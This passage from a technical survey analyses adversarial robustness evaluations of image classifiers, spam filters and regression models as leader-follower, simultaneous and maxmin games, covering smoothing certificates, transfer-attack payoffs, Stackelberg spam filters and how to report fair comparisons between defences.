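where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the worst case, the region with that label is a half-space and the attacker moves directly away from it. Moving by $r$ lowers the label's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/s)$, which stays above 1/2 up to the stated distance.

The developer has to estimate $p$ from random draws. Suppose $s=0.5$ and the network gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, which was chosen beforehand from separate draws. Then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 1.23. The 0.1% chance of error comes only from the noise draws. The certificate is equally valid regardless of how many images the network was trained on and whether training reached an equilibrium.

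A certified radius shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a network that labels every image as a cat has an unlimited certified radius everywhere. To estimate how often the classifier is both stable and correct on the population, the developer needs labelled images that were not used to train or choose the network.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 such images have the correct label and a certified radius at least as large as the attack radius. The estimated certified accuracy is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

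$$0.6\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}=0.6\pm0.030,$$

or 57.0% to 63.0%. With 10,000 images, the margin would be about one point. False certificates add a small error, on average at most one per 1,000 images at the confidence level used here.

The KL argument also works on these images. Setting $e^{-1000\gamma}=0.05$ for 95% confidence in a lower limit gives $\gamma=0.003$. The error rate of 40% can then rise to at most 43.8%, so certified accuracy is at least 56.2%. The bound has to hold for only one classifier, because the developer fixed the network before drawing the images. It therefore needs no covering number, and 1,000 held-out images give a useful guarantee even though 50,000 training images don't.

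| Guarantee | Game | Data it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training loss | Leader-follower, sample | The $N$ training points | Exact worst shifts |
| Sinha and colleagues | Leader-follower, with a penalty on movement | Population, from the training sample | Smooth loss |
| Bennouna and colleagues | Leader-follower, with budgets for poisoning and sampling error | Population, from a partly corrupted training sample | Independent draws before corruption, bounded loss, compact data space, slack in radius and $\alpha$, exact maximum, $N$ large relative to the covering number |
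| Liu and colleagues | Leader-follower, with Wasserstein and KL budgets | Population, from the training sample | Independent draws, compact data space, slack in the Wasserstein budget, exact maximum, $N$ large relative to the covering number |
| Smoothing certificate | Leader-follower at one input | That input, whatever the training sample | Gaussian noise and enough draws; the label may be wrong |
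| Held-out interval for certified accuracy | Leader-follower, population | Population, from the held-out sample | Independent draws from the same distribution, network fixed beforehand, valid certificate for each input |

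## Which game an evaluation plays, and how to compare defences

Every robustness test is one of the three games, depending on which side, if either, sees the other's choice before making its own. Two published accuracies can therefore differ because the attackers knew different things, even if neither defence is better.

### The order of play in common tests

| Test | Who knows what | Game |
|---|---|---|
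| Adaptive attack on the finished model | The attacker knows the model | Leader-follower |
| Query attack, in which the attacker sends inputs and observes the outputs | The attacker learns about the model from its answers | Leader-follower |
| Transfer attack prepared on substitute models | Neither side sees the other's choice | Simultaneous |
| Stored set of altered inputs, available before the developer trains or tunes the classifier | The developer can know the attack | Maxmin |
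| Defence that adapts at test time, facing an attacker who ignores the adaptation | The defence sees the attack | Maxmin |

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify the first three tests in the same way. The classification of the other two depends on what each side knows. If the classifier is older than the stored set, and the people who built the set didn't use that classifier, neither side saw the other's choice and the test is a simultaneous game. If the attacker knows how a defence adapts, the adaptation rule is the defender's first move, and the test is again a leader-follower game.

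None of these tests gives an equilibrium value directly. An adaptive attack estimates the robust loss of one classifier, and a transfer attack gives the payoff for one classifier and one attack. Solving the simultaneous game requires the payoffs for every combination of classifier and attack under consideration.

### Nine transfer attacks on 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues measured such payoffs for image classifiers. They collected undefended networks and took defended ones from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attacks. The attackers prepared their shifts on 18 of the 181 models, and the other 163 served as targets. The attack radius was 8/255 on CIFAR10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

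In the game, the defender deploys either an undefended or a defended model, and the attacker prepares its attack on either an undefended or a defended substitute. The payoff is the average error rate on the attacked images. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM, a gradient-based transfer attack:

| Dataset | Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
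| CIFAR10 | Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On both datasets, the attacker does better when its substitute is the same type as the target. On CIFAR10, there is a pure equilibrium in which both players choose defended models. The error rate at this equilibrium is 29.47%, and it would fall to 15.68% if only the attacker switched or rise to 29.82% if only the defender did.

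On ImageNet, no pair of pure choices is stable. Against a defended substitute, the defender prefers an undefended target. The attacker then prefers an undefended substitute, which makes the defender return to a defended target, and so on. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses an undefended model with a probability $q$ that makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q).$$

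This gives $q=21.53\%$ and an error rate of 36.07%. The attacker uses an undefended substitute 5.28% of the time.

In the leader-follower version, the attacker learns which type of model the defender has deployed. The defender's best choice on both datasets is then a defended model. The error rate stays at 29.47% on CIFAR10 and rises to 36.41% on ImageNet, 0.34 percentage points above the simultaneous value. The same payoffs give the maxmin value, which Fenaux and colleagues don't report. An attacker who had to commit to one type of substitute first could guarantee an error rate of 29.47% on CIFAR10 and 34.84% on ImageNet.

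Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for each attack on each dataset. The leader-follower error rate was higher in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.05 to 1.04 points on CIFAR10 and by 0.02 to 0.64 points on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the difference was zero on CIFAR10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

### What the result implies about transparency

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can weaken its security just by revealing whether its model is defended. This conclusion depends on their leader-follower game allowing the leader only pure strategies. As they point out, the error rate in that game can then never be lower than the error rate in the simultaneous game.

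If the ImageNet defender instead announces that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time but keeps each draw secret, an attacker who knows this probability still can't raise the error rate above 36.07%. Publishing the policy therefore doesn't increase the error rate, and the extra 0.34 points come from revealing the draw. The experiment supports keeping secret which model answers a particular query, but it gives no reason to hide the defence method or the probabilities.

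The advice to mix in undefended models is also risky. If the attacker learns the draw, it can match its substitute to the model each time, and the error rate becomes

$$0.2153\times58.16+0.7847\times36.41=41.1\%.$$

Compared with always using a defended model, mixing gains the defender 0.34 points if the draw stays secret and loses 4.7 points if it leaks. Mixing is therefore worse on average if the draw leaks more than about 7% of the time.

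Sampling error also matters because the reported differences are small and have no error margins. If the true difference is zero, errors in the four payoffs can only make it look positive. The pure equilibrium on CIFAR10 depends on a 0.35-point difference between payoffs of 29.82% and 29.47%, measured with a substitute of median robustness among the defended models. With the least robust defended model as the substitute, the corresponding payoffs are 22.28% and 22.61%. The defender then prefers an undefended target, and the equilibrium is mixed, with an undefended model used about 10% of the time.

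The attacker's choice of substitute model has a larger effect. Earlier benchmarks prepared transfer attacks only on undefended models. Under that restriction, the best of the nine attacks raised the error rate of defended CIFAR10 models by 4.61 points. With a defended substitute, the best attack raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the increase was 2.15 times as large with a defended substitute. Two transfer tests with the same order of play can therefore give very different scores if the attackers use different substitutes.

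The attack doesn't seem to need an especially robust substitute. Fenaux and colleagues used ten substitutes of increasing robustness to attack the defended CIFAR10 models, and the correlation between a substitute's robustness and the attack's success lay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for every attack. But with only ten substitutes, this doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

### Spam filters trained for different orders of play

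One can also train a separate model for each order of play and compare them on the same data, instead of testing finished models. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) did this for spam filters in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. They argue that a filter designed for simultaneous play is a sound choice only if the sender acts rationally and has no information about the filter, and the game has a single equilibrium. A spammer who can probe the filter does have information about it, so Brückner and Scheffer propose a leader-follower model.

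In both models, the filter computes a score $w\cdot x$ from a message's features $x$ and marks the message as spam if the score is positive. The filter minimizes its average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\rho_f}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. The sender minimizes an objective that rises with the score of every message, spam or not, because the sender wants all messages delivered. This objective also includes $\rho_s/2$ times the average squared change to the messages. The game isn't zero-sum, so the ordering of $V_{\text{lead}}$, $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ doesn't apply.

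If the sender's cost is linear in the score and all messages have equal weight, its best reply is to move every message from $x_i$ to

$$x_i-\frac{w}{\rho_s}.$$

This lowers every score by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_s$. For example, if the weight vector has length 2 and $\rho_s=8$, each score falls by 0.5. A filter that moves first accounts for the fact that larger weights will cause larger changes. In the simultaneous game, the filter treats the sender's changes as fixed when it chooses its weights.

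Leader-follower problems of this kind can be NP-hard even if all costs and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by assuming that the sender's loss is convex and smooth and that every point in the feature space corresponds to a possible message. The sender then has a single best reply in feature space, and the two-level problem becomes a single-level constrained optimisation problem. This problem generally isn't convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum instead of an equilibrium.

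In the simultaneous game, the main difficulty is uniqueness. Brückner and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if the following conditions hold:

- Both players choose from compact convex sets.
- Their losses are convex and smooth, with equal second derivatives.
- Their penalties are strongly convex and large enough.
- Both players give each message the same weight, or the penalty for changing one message doesn't depend on the changes to the others.

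For their version of logistic regression with equal weights on all messages, the penalties are large enough if

$$\rho_f\,\rho_s\ge1.$$

The number of training messages cancels out of this condition, so a larger sample doesn't make uniqueness easier or harder to guarantee. In 2010, Kanzow found a flaw in an earlier proof by Brückner and Scheffer. The proof inferred a property of the sum of two matrices from the eigenvalues of each matrix, which isn't valid in general. In tests with 400 emails, different starting points still led to the same equilibrium when $\rho_f\rho_s$ was as low as 1/4. At much lower values, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

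### How the spam filters performed over time

Brückner and Scheffer compared the filters on four email collections. For each collection, they trained every method 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000. They divided the later messages into 20 consecutive periods and compared the methods' F-measures in each period. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). The table shows the number of periods, out of 80, in which one method was significantly better or worse than another.

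| Method | Better / worse than a standard support vector machine | Better / worse than logistic regression | Better / worse than the simultaneous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 72 / 0 | 72 / 0 | – |
| Leader-follower, logistic sender loss | 69 / 6 | 57 / 5 | 16 / 14 |
| Leader-follower, linear sender loss | 54 / 6 | 48 / 6 | 17 / 33 |
| Leader-follower, worst-case sender | 50 / 8 | 29 / 0 | 2 / 57 |

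Brückner and Scheffer emphasise that the leader-follower model with logistic loss has more wins than losses against every other method. But it effectively drew with the simultaneous model, winning 16 periods and losing 14, with about 50 undecided. The simultaneous model also has a better record than the leader-follower model against the two standard methods. These results give no reason to prefer either order of play.

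The test couldn't settle that question because the senders had never encountered these filters. Their messages changed over the years for other reasons, including other filters. The experiment measures how well each model predicts that change. The worst-case model did poorly, which suggests that the senders were less hostile than a zero-sum game assumes. Most methods performed about equally well on the collection that covered only about three months, in which the emails had little time to change.

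Brückner and colleagues later extended the work on the simultaneous game but did not compare it with leader-follower models. Their game-based filters outperformed standard ones most with small and medium samples, and the advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 emails. One of the two training algorithms took up to 150 times as long as training a standard filter.

They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the order of play. The filter and the sender each computed an equilibrium strategy from a different sample of 400 emails, so neither had access to the other's actual choice. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions on emails from a service provider.

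| Emails | Logistic regression | Simultaneous model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Altered by the equilibrium sender | 0.912 | 0.925 |

Which filter is better depends on whether the sender reacts. The result also depends on $\rho_s$, which determines how much the sender changes its messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_s$ from newer emails but found that it had almost no effect on performance there, so they fixed it at 8 for this model. This parameter has the same role in comparing spam filters as the attack radius has for images, and a different value could change the ranking.

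### Faster solvers for the leader-follower version

Later work has mostly concentrated on a regression version with squared losses. Li and Liu, in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, describe the set-up. The learner wants to predict $y_i$, and the data provider wants the prediction to be $z_i$ but pays $\gamma$ times the squared change to the input. After the provider's best reply, the prediction is

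$$\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the provider's target. If $\lVert w\rVert^2=\gamma$, the prediction lands exactly halfway between them.

The learner has to choose $w$ with this reply in mind. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) replaces an earlier bisection method with a single semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, and then with a second-order cone program that is quicker to solve. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) changes variables so that the learner minimises a sum of squares over the unit sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between solving a linear system and projecting the result onto the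 sphere. The system's matrix never changes, so the algorithm can factorise it once and reuse the factorisation.

For other losses, *Solving Stackelberg prediction games using inexact hyper-gradient methods* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximate gradient that includes the effect of the learner's choice on the attacker's reply. The paper reports that this method is orders of magnitude faster than previous ones. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker has a single best reply. In its pessimistic model, the learner prepares for whichever of the attacker's equally good replies harms it most.

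A faster solver doesn't reduce sampling error. Li and Liu claim that the learner's estimate converges to the true weights as $N$ grows, even if the number of features $d$ stays at a fixed fraction of $N$. That seems too strong. As $\gamma$ grows, the game turns into ordinary regression, where noise of variance $\sigma^2$ leaves an average squared error of about

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{N-d}.$$

With half as many features as training points, this error stays near $\sigma^2$ however large the sample is. It would approach zero only if $d/N$ tended to zero or the noise disappeared.

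### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences clean an input, or adjust the network to it, just before labelling it. If a tester computes shifts against the underlying network and only then switches on the defence, the defence has the advantage of moving second, against an attack that didn't account for it. A high score in this test doesn't show how well the defence would do against an attacker who knows its adaptation rule.

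In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce and others carefully evaluated several defences that adapt at test time and found that none significantly improved on static defences. Some made the underlying network less robust while requiring more computation for each prediction.

This fits the result from the maxmin section that a fixed rule for labelling one input at a time is itself a classifier. The attacker can include the adaptation in its search and optimise against the final label. If the adaptation is hard to differentiate, the attacker can query the complete system or approximate its gradients. A failed gradient attack is then weak evidence of robustness, because the gradients may be useless. A defence that uses a whole batch of inputs needs a test in which the attacker controls as much of the batch as it would in practice.

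### How to score randomised defences

If a defence picks a network at random or adds random noise, the attacker should maximise the average loss over the random draws. An attack computed on one draw and tested on another is a transfer attack between two versions of the same defence, and it can miss shifts that work against most draws. The tester should estimate accuracy on draws that the attacker didn't use.

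Standard test suites can lead to the opposite mistake, because they often try several attacks on each image and count the image as an error if any of them succeeds. Suppose a randomised classifier is right 90% of the time whatever the shift. Over four independent attempts, it will be right every time on only about 66% of images. That is its accuracy against an attacker with four attempts, and it understates the 90% accuracy against an attacker with one.

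Two defences that both score 60% against a single attempt can also score differently against repeated attempts. A deterministic classifier that withstands every allowed shift on 60% of images still scores 60% after five attempts. A randomised one that labels each image correctly with 60% probability under the worst shift is right all five times on 7.8% of images. A useful report on a randomised defence therefore includes its accuracy against one attempt, against a stated number of attempts, and against an attacker who learns the random draw.

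### The game behind RobustBench

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which attacks the finished model, so the benchmark is a leader-follower test with pure strategies. According to Fenaux and colleagues, it uses the same attack radii as their experiments (8/255 for CIFAR10 and 4/255 for ImageNet) and evaluates ImageNet models on 5,000 images.

The rules published with the benchmark in 2020 restrict the main ranking to classifiers that are deterministic, have usable gradients and run no optimisation when they label an input. This excludes many randomised and adaptive defences, whose scores depend most on the order of play. The ranking is more consistent as a result, but a high rank is weak evidence of how well a model would do as part of a secret mixture.

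The ranking is also subject to sampling error. At 60% accuracy on 5,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Models tested on the same images share some of this error, so a comparison between two of them can be more precise than their separate margins imply.

Suppose two deterministic defences face the same 1,000 held-out images. Only the first is right on 50 of them, and only the second is right on 35. The first is then 1.5 points more accurate. The 95% interval for the difference is

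$$0.015\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.050+0.035-0.015^2}{1000}}=0.015\pm0.018,$$

so the data don't show which is better. If one treated the two tests as independent, with accuracies near 50%, the margin would be about 4.4 points. The paired calculation requires results for each image, which a leaderboard's overall percentages don't provide.

### Two defences that change places

The following example compares a fixed classifier with one that adapts at test time. It uses ten test inputs on a line and an attack radius of 0.4. One negative input is at $-0.3$ and four are at $-0.5$. One positive input is at 0.3 and four are at 0.5.

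Defence A labels an input positive if it is above 0. Defence B uses the batch average as its threshold, so it can correct for a shift that affects all inputs. Without an attack, the average is 0 and both defences label all ten inputs correctly.

The **stored set** contains every input after a shift of 0.4 to the right. The negative input that started at $-0.3$ is now at 0.1, so A mislabels it. B's threshold also moves to 0.4, and B labels everything correctly.

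In a **transfer attack**, the attacker uses a substitute model with a fixed threshold at 0 and moves every input 0.4 towards the other class. The inputs that started at $-0.3$ and 0.3 cross the threshold. The batch average stays at 0, so both defences misclassify these two inputs.

**Adaptive attack.** A still makes only two errors, because the attacker can't move any of the other inputs past 0. Against B, the attacker can also move the threshold. It moves all five negative inputs and two of the positive inputs at 0.5 to the right, and moves the other three positive inputs left to $-0.1$, 0.1 and 0.1. The threshold is then 0.16, so B mislabels those three. No allowed attack causes more errors.

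| Test | Game | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored set | Maxmin, since B adapts to the stored inputs | 90% | 100% |
| Transfer attack | Simultaneous | 80% | 80% |
| Adaptive attack | Leader-follower | 80% | 70% |

B is better if shifts affect all inputs alike and nobody is trying to exploit the threshold. A is better if an attacker knows the defence and controls the whole batch. If the attacker controlled only one input in a large batch, B's threshold would barely move and the two defences would perform almost equally well.

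With B, errors within a batch aren't independent either. A test on 1,000 inputs in a single batch is closer to one observation of B's behaviour than to 1,000, so the tester needs many batches to estimate the sampling error.

### What a fair comparison must state

1. **Order of play.** State which side commits first, and whether the developer trained or tuned the defence after seeing the attack.
2. **What the attacker knows.** List its access to the weights, training data, outputs and adaptation rule, the substitutes it can use, and the number of attempts.
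3. **Pure or mixed strategies.** If the defence is random, say whether the attacker knows the probabilities or the draw, and when the server draws again.
4. **Loss.** Name the loss used in training, the one the attacker maximises and the one in the final score.
5. **Attack radius.** Give the distance measure as well as the number. If the attacker pays for changes instead of facing a limit, give the size of that cost.
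6. **Training or held-out data.** Say which images the score covers, and whether anyone used them to choose a checkpoint or tune the defence.
7. **Sampling error.** Give an interval for the difference between the defences on the same inputs, and repeat the training to see how much the result varies between runs.
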